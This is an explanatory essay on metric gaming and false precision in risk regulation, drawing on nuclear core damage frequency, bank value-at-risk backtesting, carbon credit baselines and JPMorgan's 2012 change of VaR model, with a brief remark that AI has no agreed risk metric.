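# Metric gaming and false precision in the regulation of risk, and what they mean for an AI risk metric

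## Summary risk numbers and how regulators use them

A summary risk metric is a single number or grade that represents how likely and how large a harm is, and that a rule or decision depends on. Bank supervisors use such a number to set how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Nuclear regulators use one when an operator asks to change a reactor's equipment or procedures. Companies that want to offset their emissions rely on a count of the tonnes of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has kept out of the atmosphere.

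Because a number like this is distinct from the risk it describes, anyone who relies on it faces two problems. Metric gaming occurs when the party being assessed improves the number because of the consequences attached to it, without a matching change in the risk. False precision is stating or using a number more exactly than the evidence allows.

### Risk and the numbers that stand for it

The word "risk" has no single agreed meaning. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that economists sometimes use it for variability. In finance it can mean uncertainty about returns, while safety engineers use it for the probability of an event together with its consequences. Here it has the engineers' sense, covering both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

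The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, breaks risk into three questions. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, give them as what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. A full answer is a long list of scenarios, each with its own probability *p* and consequence *c*. It is hard to set a limit on a list, so analysts often shrink it to a sum:

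expected harm = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

Reducing the list to a sum can hide important differences between risks. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people. Its expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. A second plant, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000, has the same expected harm. Few people would want to regulate the two plants the same way, but someone who sees only the sum cannot tell them apart. Siu and colleagues accept that the product of probability and consequence is convenient for comparison with numerical safety goals, but add that it carries less information than the list.

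The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) gives seven verbal definitions of risk and, separately, a set of metrics for describing it, such as the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. It states that none of these metrics is risk itself and that one can always question whether a given metric is appropriate. According to the glossary, expected loss, for example, is informative for large populations and for individual risk, but not otherwise.

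Regulators often move a further step away from the harm by using a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute than the risk and that they expect to rise and fall with it. The NRC's main proxy is several steps removed from the agency's goal, which is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby. To make that goal measurable, the NRC decided that the plant's contribution to cancer deaths nearby should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer deaths from all other causes. That limit is about two in a million per person per year, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026).

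Estimating the risk of cancer death from a particular plant requires modelling how radioactive material would escape, where it would travel and whom it would reach. So for many decisions the NRC instead uses core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. But if the containment building around a damaged core holds, the accident may harm almost nobody outside, and the same CDF implies more public harm near a city than in a desert. CDF is a good proxy for public harm only to the extent that core damage leads to harm in roughly the way the NRC assumed.

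### Why regulators want one number

Summary numbers are attractive partly because they make different risks easier to compare. Siu and colleagues value the calculation behind CDF partly for this reason, since it puts reactor accidents that begin with a burst pipe, an oil fire in the turbine hall or a hurricane's storm surge on one scale. Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012) studied international rankings such as the World Bank's Doing Business indicators in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, and suggested that ready-made figures also save decision makers time, money and expertise. They expected this to matter most in offices with many decisions to make.

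A number also makes a threshold possible, meaning a value at which the regulator's response changes. Davis and colleagues note that a rule in the form of a formula gives the same output for the same inputs, whoever applies it and whenever they do so. The thresholds for licence changes in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) come close to this:

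- If a change would raise a plant's CDF by less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, the agency will consider it and does not require a calculation of the plant's total CDF.
- If the increase would be between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000, the agency will consider the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- If the increase would be above 1 in 100,000, the agency would not normally consider the change.

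The NRC describes these boundaries as "indicative values only", and its staff also consider safety margins and whether several independent layers of protection remain. In the international survey that Gordon and colleagues summarise, Swiss law makes a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a limit for existing plants, while American and Japanese regulators treat the same figure as an objective. The Dutch limit is a hundred times stricter. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, although Swedish operators have to choose and justify their own. A threshold can therefore be anything from a legal limit to a reason to look more closely, and the pressure to produce a favourable number varies accordingly.

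Publishing a number and a rule also makes a regulator more accountable, because outsiders can check whether it followed the rule. Davis and colleagues, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, argue that this appeals most to officials whom people do not trust, since a decision based on public numbers seems to leave no room for favouritism. They add that the choice of numbers may still be quite subjective. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, reasoned similarly about its check on banks' risk models. In its *Application guidance* (2019), the Committee concedes that the check has limited power to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. It kept the check because it preferred a clear but imperfect framework to pure judgment.

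It is reasonable for regulators to prefer summary numbers, but Davis and colleagues warn that turning detailed knowledge into comparable numbers strips away context. They also describe what organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. For example, an engineer may estimate a risk as "about 3 in 100,000, give or take a factor of ten", but by the time the estimate has passed through three offices, a minister may quote it without the uncertainty range.

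### Four features of a regime

How far anyone can trust a summary number depends heavily on the arrangements around it, and four of these matter in every regime.

The regulated party usually computes the number itself, which is known as self-reporting. This is mostly for practical reasons. A bank knows its own trades and a plant operator knows its own pumps and valves, and a regulator would need an enormous staff to reconstruct either from outside. But self-reporting also means that the party with the most to gain from a favourable number produces it. Regulators can require an outside check or redo some of the calculation themselves. The NRC, for example, maintains its own risk models of all the commercial reactors operating in the United States.

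**What the measured party may choose.** Rules seldom fix a calculation completely, so the party being measured has some discretion over the model, data and assumptions. Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a standard formula misses whatever is peculiar to the case. Siu and colleagues stress that the accidents that matter most differ from plant to plant, depending on technical details of design and operation. The NRC therefore lets an operator choose its methods and data, but the operator must show that they suit the decision. As a result, two honest analysts can report different numbers for the same plant.

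**What depends on the result** may be money, permission to do something, or only reputation. How the reward changes with the number matters as well as its size. If a rule has a threshold, a small change in the number can be worth a great deal just above the threshold and nothing elsewhere. Every unit is worth having when the regulated party earns a fixed amount per unit. It also matters whether the number alone decides the outcome. The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that the risk estimate is one consideration among several.

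**How soon events show whether the number was right.** Comparing past risk estimates with what then happened is called backtesting, and it needs events that happen often enough to count. An estimate of tomorrow's trading losses can be checked tomorrow, but core damage frequency (CDF) is much harder to test. A reactor with a true CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year has about a 0.6 percent chance of a core damage accident over 60 years of operation. If the true figure were ten times worse, the chance would still be only about 6 percent. In either case, the plant would most likely run for 60 years without such an accident, and nobody would know which figure was right. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that these accidents are too rare to validate the models against accident statistics. The NRC bases its confidence on other evidence, such as failure data for individual components, reviews of the models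 and inspections.

### Three regimes

**Bank trading risk.** Value-at-risk (VaR) is the trading loss that a bank should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but the figure doesn't show how much more. Supervisors allow some banks to compute their risk with their own internal models, and the more risk a model reports, the more capital the bank must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum requirements for these models and leaves their precise design to the banks. Under its current standards, the capital requirement is based on a related measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. VaR remains the measure for backtesting. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach* (2023), supervisors count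 exceptions, the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its reported VaR, over the latest 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three. A bank with too many must hold more capital, and in serious cases its supervisor can forbid it to use the model.

**Carbon credits.** A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has avoided emitting or has removed from the air. It is unusual among risk metrics because it counts harm avoided, so the party reporting it wants a high number, whereas a bank wants a low one. The developer of a forest protection project, for example, estimates the emissions that would have occurred without the project, called the baseline, and receives credits for the difference between the baseline and actual emissions. Verra, a non-profit, runs the most widely used crediting programme.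 Its rules require the developer to fill in the project documents and an outside body to check them (*VCS Version 5 Overview of VCS Program Updates and Effective Dates*).

Most buyers use credits voluntarily, but governments' role is growing. Voluntary use made up 76 percent of the credits used in 2024, down from 91 percent a year earlier, S&P Global reported. Official acceptance also affects the price. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) lists credits that international airlines may use among those that sell at a premium. Nobody can confirm that the number was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the forest without the project. Verra provides for projects to reassess their baselines, but a new baseline is also an estimate.

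**Nuclear power.** CDF usually comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists the ways a plant can fail, gives each a probability and adds them up. American operators typically have a PRA of their own plant and use it when they ask the NRC to change their licence, for example to let them test a piece of safety equipment less often or take longer to repair it before the rules require further action. The NRC is more likely to approve a change if the plant's CDF is low and the calculated increase is small. NRC staff also use operators' PRAs and the agency's own models to judge how serious an inspection finding is. Gordon and colleagues describe a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as a common international benchmark, and say that the benchmark is often stricter for new designs than for old ones.

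| | Bank trading risk (VaR) | Carbon credits (tonnes avoided) | Nuclear power (CDF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who computes the number** | The bank, with a model that its supervisor has approved | The project developer; an outside body checks the documents | The operator; the US regulator also has models of its own |
| **What they may choose** | The design of the model, within minimum standards | The baseline and the data behind it, within the programme's rules | Methods, data and assumptions, which the operator must justify |
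| **What depends on the result** | Required capital, and permission to keep using the model | How many credits the developer can sell | Approval of licence changes, together with other evidence |
| **How soon events show whether it was right** | Within about a year, though not conclusively | Never directly | Rarely within the life of a plant |

AI has no agreed summary risk metric as of late 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus even on the best current methods for modelling AI risks.

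## What counts as gaming a metric

Suppose a bank's reported value-at-risk (VaR) falls from $12 million to $10 million in a year, and its supervisor lets it hold less capital as a result. The supervisor would like to know whether the bank has become safer. Several quite different events could have produced the same fall:

| What happened | What to call it |
|---|---|
| The bank sold its riskiest positions. | Real improvement |
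| The bank switched to another permitted model because that model gives a lower figure. | Gaming |
| The bank hid some of its trades from the supervisor. | Fraud |
| An analyst made a mistake that happened to lower the figure. | Honest error |
| The bank's risk staff believed that markets had become calmer, and would have assumed so whatever depended on the figure. | Sincere optimism |

Metric gaming means improving the number because of what depends on it, without a matching change in the risk. The "because" is causal and doesn't require intent. A bank meets that condition if it would have reported a different figure had no capital depended on it. The line between gaming and optimism is therefore blurred, since people find it easier to believe what benefits them. If the bank's assumptions became optimistic only once capital depended on them, it has gamed the number, even if its staff sincerely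 hold the new view.

Fraud fits the same definition, but it involves lying about a fact or breaking a rule. Volkswagen, for example, committed fraud when it fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The term "gaming" is more useful if it covers only choices that the rules allow or fail to forbid. A regulator can punish fraud under existing rules but usually has to change the rules to stop gaming.

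Some cases from school testing are harder to classify. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating, which was plainly fraud. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) describes an experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, then argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. Most people thought this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

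Averages can also improve because of who takes part. If only the banks whose models give low figures choose to use them, the average VaR from such models will be low even though no bank has changed anything. This selection becomes gaming when the party being measured does the selecting. Campbell reports that when employment offices rated their staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

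Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that when a hospital reports meeting a target, someone who sees only the reported number can't tell which of four things happened. The hospital may be performing well everywhere, or performing well where the government measures it and unacceptably poorly elsewhere. It may also have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or have missed it and hidden the failure behind ambiguous definitions. For a risk metric, the second case counts as gaming if the party shifts its effort because of the metric and the total risk stays the same, because the number is supposed to represent all of the risk and only the measured part has fallen.

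### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Most writing on the subject goes back to two remarks from the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart made one of them in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy that he presented at a conference in Sydney in 1975 (reprinted in 1984). He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had begun to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the one that had tracked incomes most steadily.

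By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry on *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. The entry describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. A 1985 comparison by Andersen, cited in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, provides somewhat better evidence. Andersen found that in each of a range of developed economies, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted measures did.

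People now usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is catchier than Goodhart's but also a much stronger claim, because a relationship can weaken without becoming useless. Strathern's version also leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the number.

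Campbell's law is closer to gaming. Campbell, who first presented it in 1974, wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police have solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the rate. Some burglars probably confessed to crimes they had not committed. So the clearance rate became less accurate, and courts also gave shorter sentences to people who admitted to more crimes. Campbell took such evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

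### How a metric can fail without gaming

A metric can fail even if everyone is honest. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a metric can fail, only one of which requires a party whose goals differ from the regulator's. They call what the regulator wants *G* and the metric *M*, and assume the regulator accepts only cases where *M* is above a cut-off.

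The regressional variant needs nothing more than random error:

*M* = *G* + error

Suppose a buyer picks the ten forest projects with the highest reported benefits out of a hundred. Some of them are the best, but others were picked because an honest estimate came out too high. As a group, the ten will deliver less than they reported. If true benefits and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the errors average zero, a project that reports 10 units above the average will typically deliver only 5 above it. The same effect may explain part of what Goodhart saw, since central banks chose the measures with the steadiest records and some of that steadiness was probably luck.

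When errors are normally distributed, choosing a higher *M* still brings a higher *G* on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this can reverse when very large errors are common enough. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of *G*, then *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top values of *M*, which are largely the ones with the biggest errors.

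In the extremal variant, selection pushes cases into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings become a worse guide to the likely damage as the wind gets stronger. In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relationship. Someone who uses a map of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong.

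In the adversarial variant, another party acts on the metric for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. They describe the effect of the reward with a simple sum:

the other party's new goal = its old goal + the regulator's metric

The regulator's goal, fewer live cobras, does not enter the calculation. A bank or project developer is in the same situation when its income depends on a number it reports itself. It can also exploit the other mechanisms, for example by moving its business into a range where it knows the metric works badly. But three of the four mechanisms can operate without such a party, so a metric's failure is weak evidence of gaming.

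### How much of a reported improvement is real

A small model in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom's helps to show what gaming depends on. A company can reduce its risk by an amount *a*, and can also make cosmetic changes that improve the reported number by *g* and leave the risk alone. It therefore reports an improvement of *a* + *g*, and it earns a reward *b* for each unit reported. Both kinds of change get harder the more of them it makes, so their costs rise with the square of the amount:

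profit = *b*(*a* + *g*) − c_a·*a*²/2 − c_g·*g*²/2

Here c_a and c_g represent how costly real and cosmetic changes are. The company will keep reducing its risk until the next unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit costs c_a·*a*, so the company stops at *a* = *b*/c_a. By the same reasoning, it stops making cosmetic changes at *g* = *b*/c_g. The cosmetic share of the reported improvement is then:

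*g*/(*a* + *g*) = (*b*/c_g) / (*b*/c_a + *b*/c_g) = c_a/(c_a + c_g)

If real reduction costs four times as much as cosmetic change, the share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. The reward *b* cancels out, so a larger reward does not change it. With c_a = 4 and c_g = 1, the amounts are as follows, and the last row shows the effect of audits that raise c_g to 4:

| | Real change | Cosmetic change | Reported improvement | Cosmetic share |
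|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 4 per unit | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Reward of 8 per unit | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Reward of 4 per unit, with audits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Doubling the reward doubles the real reduction from 1 unit to 2, but it also doubles the overstatement from 4 units to 8. The regulator's total payment rises from 20 to 80, so it pays 40 for each real unit instead of 20. The audits don't change the real reduction, but they cut the reported improvement from 5 units to 2. Audits that successfully reduce gaming can therefore look like a failure to anyone who watches only the reported number.

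The constant share comes from the assumption that both costs rise with the square of the amount. If the company first had to pay consultants a fixed fee to find favourable assumptions, a small reward would not lead it to game the metric, but a larger one could. If it could find only a few such assumptions, then past some point a larger reward would lead only to more real reductions. The shape of the cost also matters in more elaborate models. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies people who alter their data to influence a prediction model. It finds that standard ways of adjusting the model for this are inappropriate if the cost of altering a figure depends on the percentage change rather than the absolute one.

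In the small model, the two kinds of effort are also separate, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study workers who must divide their attention between tasks. Paying such a worker more for one task draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if other important work is hard enough to measure, it can be best to pay a fixed wage that doesn't depend on any measured result. Similarly, a regulator who strongly rewards reducing the measured part of a risk can leave the total risk higher than before.

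A regulator seldom knows how costly either kind of change is. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a case in which a worker has two tasks, is the only one who knows which takes less effort, and has an incentive to concentrate on that one.

### How researchers tell gaming from error

Nobody can observe *g* directly, so researchers look for patterns that gaming would leave and honest error would not.

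One such pattern is an error that grows with the incentive. In the model, the overstatement is *b*/c_g, which rises with the reward even though the cosmetic share stays the same. There is no reason to expect honest mistakes to grow with the reward. Researchers can therefore compare errors where a lot depends on the number with errors where little does, as Begley and colleagues did for banks' VaR. Campbell made a similar, informal comparison in Chicago. Officials there took elaborate precautions to protect the vote count and few to protect the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes and little had depended on the census.

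However, parties with more at stake may also differ in other ways. A bank may be short of capital because it is bad at modelling risk, and it would then understate its risk even without an incentive to do so. Following one bank as its capital rises and falls controls for differences between banks that stay constant, but something else may change along with its capital.

A rule with a threshold makes gaming easier to test for, because the incentive changes suddenly at the threshold while most other things change gradually. Imagine that 40 operators report a figure just below the threshold and only 3 report one just above it. If nothing depended on the threshold, the two counts should be similar. The difference shows that operators respond to the threshold, but some of them may have responded by reducing the actual risk, for example by replacing a faulty pump. To show gaming, a researcher also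 needs evidence that the actual risk does not drop at the same point. The method also requires many reports near the threshold, so it is hard to use in an industry with a few dozen plants.

Researchers can also compare the reported number with a measurement by someone who gains nothing from the result. Swinfield and colleagues did this for forest carbon projects, and an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors in Texarkana were teaching. If the differences between the two numbers go both ways, error is a good explanation. If nearly all the reported numbers are too favourable, chance is not a good explanation, but the cause could still be shared optimism, a biased official method or selection rather than gaming. The independent measurement may also be wrong. Such a comparison is therefore good evidence of how far a number is off but weaker evidence of why, unless the gap also grows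 with the incentive or jumps at a threshold.

### Three hard cases

Correcting an overstated risk estimate is not gaming, whatever the motive, and the definition needs an exception for it. Suppose a bank that wants to hold less capital adopts a more accurate model, which also reports less risk. The number improves but the bank's risk does not change, so the definition, read literally, counts this as gaming. Yet the old number was too high, and it would be odd to object to correcting it.

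A bank could still abuse the proviso by correcting only the errors that cost it money. Suppose ten trading desks each have a true VaR of $10 million, but five of their models estimate it at $12 million and the other five at $8 million. If we ignore that losses on different desks partly offset each other, the total is $100 million, which is correct. The bank then replaces the five models that overestimate VaR with accurate ones. Each replacement is an improvement that the bank could defend to its supervisor, but the total falls to $90 million, which understates the risk. A supervisor who reviews one model at a time would miss this, and would do better to check whether the bank ever adopts a model that raises its VaR figure.

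**A developer picks the most generous baseline that the rules permit.** Suppose a forest project emits 50,000 tonnes, and the rules allow the developer to assume that emissions without the project would have been 60,000, 80,000 or 100,000 tonnes. The developer can claim 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 credits for the same forest. Choosing the highest baseline to get more credits is gaming if the project has not avoided 50,000 tonnes of emissions. The developer may reply that it followed the rules, much as the Texarkana contractors did. That is a fair answer to a charge of fraud, and the people who wrote the rules may deserve more of the blame, but the extra credits still represent no extra benefit to the climate.

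The highest baseline could also be the right one, and a single project rarely provides enough evidence to tell, though a large group of projects can. If developers nearly always choose baselines from the high end of the range and independent estimates are consistently lower, coincidence is unlikely to explain the pattern.

**An engineer calculating a plant's risk leaves out an accident that colleagues also think is impossible.** This lowers the calculated risk, which benefits the plant's owner. It is not gaming if the engineer would have left the accident out even when no decision depended on the result. If the accident turns out to be possible, the omission was an honest error, though the consequences may be just as bad as those of gaming.

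This is harder to judge if the whole profession works for plant owners, because the same incentive may have shaped its shared beliefs. Asking the engineers whether they are sincere would not help, but one could check whether specialists with no stake in the plant also dismiss the accident, and whether the profession demands as much evidence for leaving out a danger as for adding one. If the outside specialists agree with the engineers, the cause is probably a shared mistake, and an independent reviewer with the same training would probably approve the calculation.

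## Choosing the model: value-at-risk in banks

Researchers have a better chance of catching metric gaming in bank trading than in carbon markets or nuclear power, because they can compare a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) with its actual results. Even then, they cannot easily tell whether a bank chose its model so that it could hold less capital.

### How VaR sets a bank's capital

In symbols, if *L* is the amount a bank's trading positions lose over some period, the 99 percent VaR is the amount *v* for which

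P(*L* > *v*) = 0.01

Nobody can look up this probability, so the bank needs a model of how prices might move. Many banks use historical simulation, which calculates what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 500 trading days. One percent of 500 is five, so the bank ranks the results and reports a figure close to the fifth-worst loss. Other banks use Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates how much prices vary and how closely they move together, then generates thousands of random price changes that fit those estimates.

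The Basel Committee's original rule for internal models, which dates from 1996, turned VaR into a capital requirement by multiplying it:

required capital = *k* × 10-day VaR

A bank could calculate ten-day VaR directly or multiply its one-day figure by √10, about 3.16. The shortcut assumes that daily results are independent and equally variable, so the variance over ten days is ten times the daily variance and the typical loss is √10 times as large. A one-day VaR of $10 million becomes a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million, and with *k* at 3 the bank must hold about $95 million.

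The multiplier *k* depends on the number of exceptions in the latest 250 trading days:

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | Rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

Most of the research on gaming covers years when this rule applied, before the switch to expected shortfall.

A bank that reports too low a VaR therefore needs less capital now but may need more later. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) starts from this trade-off. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million. If it reports the truth and stays in the green zone, it must hold $300 million in capital. If it reports $80 million, it must hold $240 million. Five exceptions would raise that to $272 million, and it would take eight to bring the requirement back to $300 million. The highest possible multiplier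 would raise it to $320 million.

If trading losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its VaR by 20 percent should expect about eight exceptions a year. The higher multiplier would then roughly cancel the saving, but the bank would have held less capital while the exceptions accumulated. Begley and colleagues point out that this delay may be valuable, because a bank short of capital today may be able to raise it more cheaply later. Besides the higher multiplier, a bank in the yellow zone has extra compliance costs, and one in the red zone may lose permission to use its model.

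### What backtesting can detect

Backtesting would deter a bank more if it reliably distinguished good models from bad ones, but a year contains too few exceptions for that. If the true chance of an exception is *p* on each day, and the days are independent, the chance of staying in the green zone is

P(4 or fewer) = Σ C(250, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(250 − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to 4

where C(250, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* days out of 250. The table applies this to an accurate model and to two that understate risk. Its second column shows how far too low the reported VaR would be if losses were normally distributed.

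| True chance of an exception | VaR too low by | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 12% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 19% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model that covers only 98 percent of days instead of 99 produces twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still has a 44 percent chance of passing without a penalty. A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but would also penalize more good ones. If the green zone ended at two exceptions, an accurate model would fail in about 46 percent of years.

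More data would help distinguish an accurate model from the 98 percent model. Over 1,000 trading days, the first should produce 10 exceptions and the second 20. Failing every model with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly reject about 8 percent of accurate models and wrongly pass about 10 percent of inaccurate ones. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank will have changed its positions and probably its model.

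The count also ignores how far a loss exceeded VaR. Suppose a trade earns a small fee on most days but has a 0.5 percent chance each day of losing $500 million. On its own, the trade has a 99 percent VaR of zero, because the large loss falls outside the 99 percent of days that VaR covers. A bank could take on many such trades and report little risk. Regulators moved to expected shortfall partly because it reflects the size of such losses.

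### How a choice among honest models lowers the number

A bank can also understate its risk using only models that its supervisor would accept. Suppose it has five such models. Each gives the true VaR on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 20 percent of the true figure. The bank calculates all five figures and adopts the model with the lowest.

The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The bank's reported VaR will therefore be too low by an average of

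1.163 × 20% ≈ 23%

If the true VaR is $10 million, the bank will typically report about $7.7 million. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the five models underestimates the true VaR, since otherwise all five would have to overestimate it. This is model shopping, choosing among permitted models the one with the lowest risk estimate. The bank can defend its chosen model to any expert, and every number it gives its supervisor is a correct output of that model.

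Real models share data and methods, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. A bank therefore gains less by shopping among them, as the last column shows.

| Models to choose from | Average understatement, independent errors | Average understatement, errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% |
| 10 | 31% | 22% |

A bank that averaged its five independent estimates would cut the typical error from 20 percent to about 9 percent and would have no bias. The bias comes from favoring low estimates, which can happen even if nobody compares the models and picks the lowest estimate. A risk department that looks for mistakes whenever a new model gives a high figure, but accepts low figures without much checking, will produce much the same bias.

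Backtesting should catch a bias this large. If losses were normally distributed, a VaR that is 23 percent too low would lead to about nine exceptions a year, and the bank would have only about a 4 percent chance of staying in the green zone. But the bank can first test the candidate models on past data and drop any that would have failed. A supervisor who counts exceptions will also see nothing wrong if the available models overstate risk by 30 percent on average, because the lowest of five will then be about right. By choosing that model, the bank gives up a margin of caution that it might need when markets become more volatile.

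### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

The best-documented change of model took place at JPMorgan Chase, then the largest American bank. Its Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014), the bank's leaders told the office in December 2011 to shrink this portfolio so that the bank would need less capital under the coming Basel rules. They also wanted the traders to keep trading costs down and stay in a position to profit if companies went bankrupt.

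Selling the positions would have been expensive. Bruno Iksil, the senior trader, proposed to buy large amounts of protection against defaults by some companies and to pay for part of it by selling protection against defaults by others. The portfolio tripled instead of shrinking, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012, measured by the net debt the contracts covered.

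In January, the office's VaR exceeded its limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. On 30 January the office adopted a new VaR model, which seemed to halve its VaR immediately. The bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the first quarter, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. When it later went back to the old model, the average for the same quarter was $129 million.

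GlobalCapital also pointed out that both models gave $60 million for the first quarter of 2011, so a reviewer who compared them on the previous year's positions would have found no difference. The models gave different results only for the 2012 portfolio, for which the office needed a lower number.

On 6 April newspapers reported Iksil's enormous positions, and a week later the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the matter a "tempest in a teapot". By then the portfolio had lost more than $1 billion. On 10 May Dimon conceded that the new model had been inadequate, and the bank revoked it. By December the losses had reached $6.2 billion, and the following year JPMorgan agreed to pay regulators $1.02 billion in penalties.

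Part of the fall in VaR came from an error in a spreadsheet formula. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank's own task force found the error. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every change looked half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the spreadsheet gave 0.2/4.2, or 4.8 percent, instead of 0.2/2.1, or 9.5 percent.

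The case therefore mixes several things that the definition of gaming tries to separate. The spreadsheet error looks honest, though people tend to check a welcome result less carefully. Changing the model to get back under the limit would be gaming, and the timing suggests this motive. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), treated the change as part of an effort to make the portfolio look less risky. The way the traders valued their positions is closer to fraud. They used whichever end of the range of market prices suited them, which hid some of the losses from their superiors. The task force found evidence that they had not made these valuations in good faith, and the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

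With the old model, the office would have stayed over its limit while it was still building the portfolio, and somebody would have had to reduce the positions or openly approve a higher limit. Even an accurate VaR would not have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion, because VaR covers a short period and a fixed set of positions. The limit also used a 95 percent level, so the office expected losses above its VaR on one day in 20.

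According to the Senate report, another calculation, the comprehensive risk measure, did show the danger. Early in 2012 it put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The actual loss was about the same size. That match means little, because the measure estimated an extreme outcome and was not a forecast, but the office had no good reason to ignore the result. According to Zeissler and colleagues, the only risk limit that the office's managers obeyed was one on losses from a 10 percent widening of credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for bearing the risk of default. The traders breached it on 22 March, and the head of the office stopped their trading the next day.

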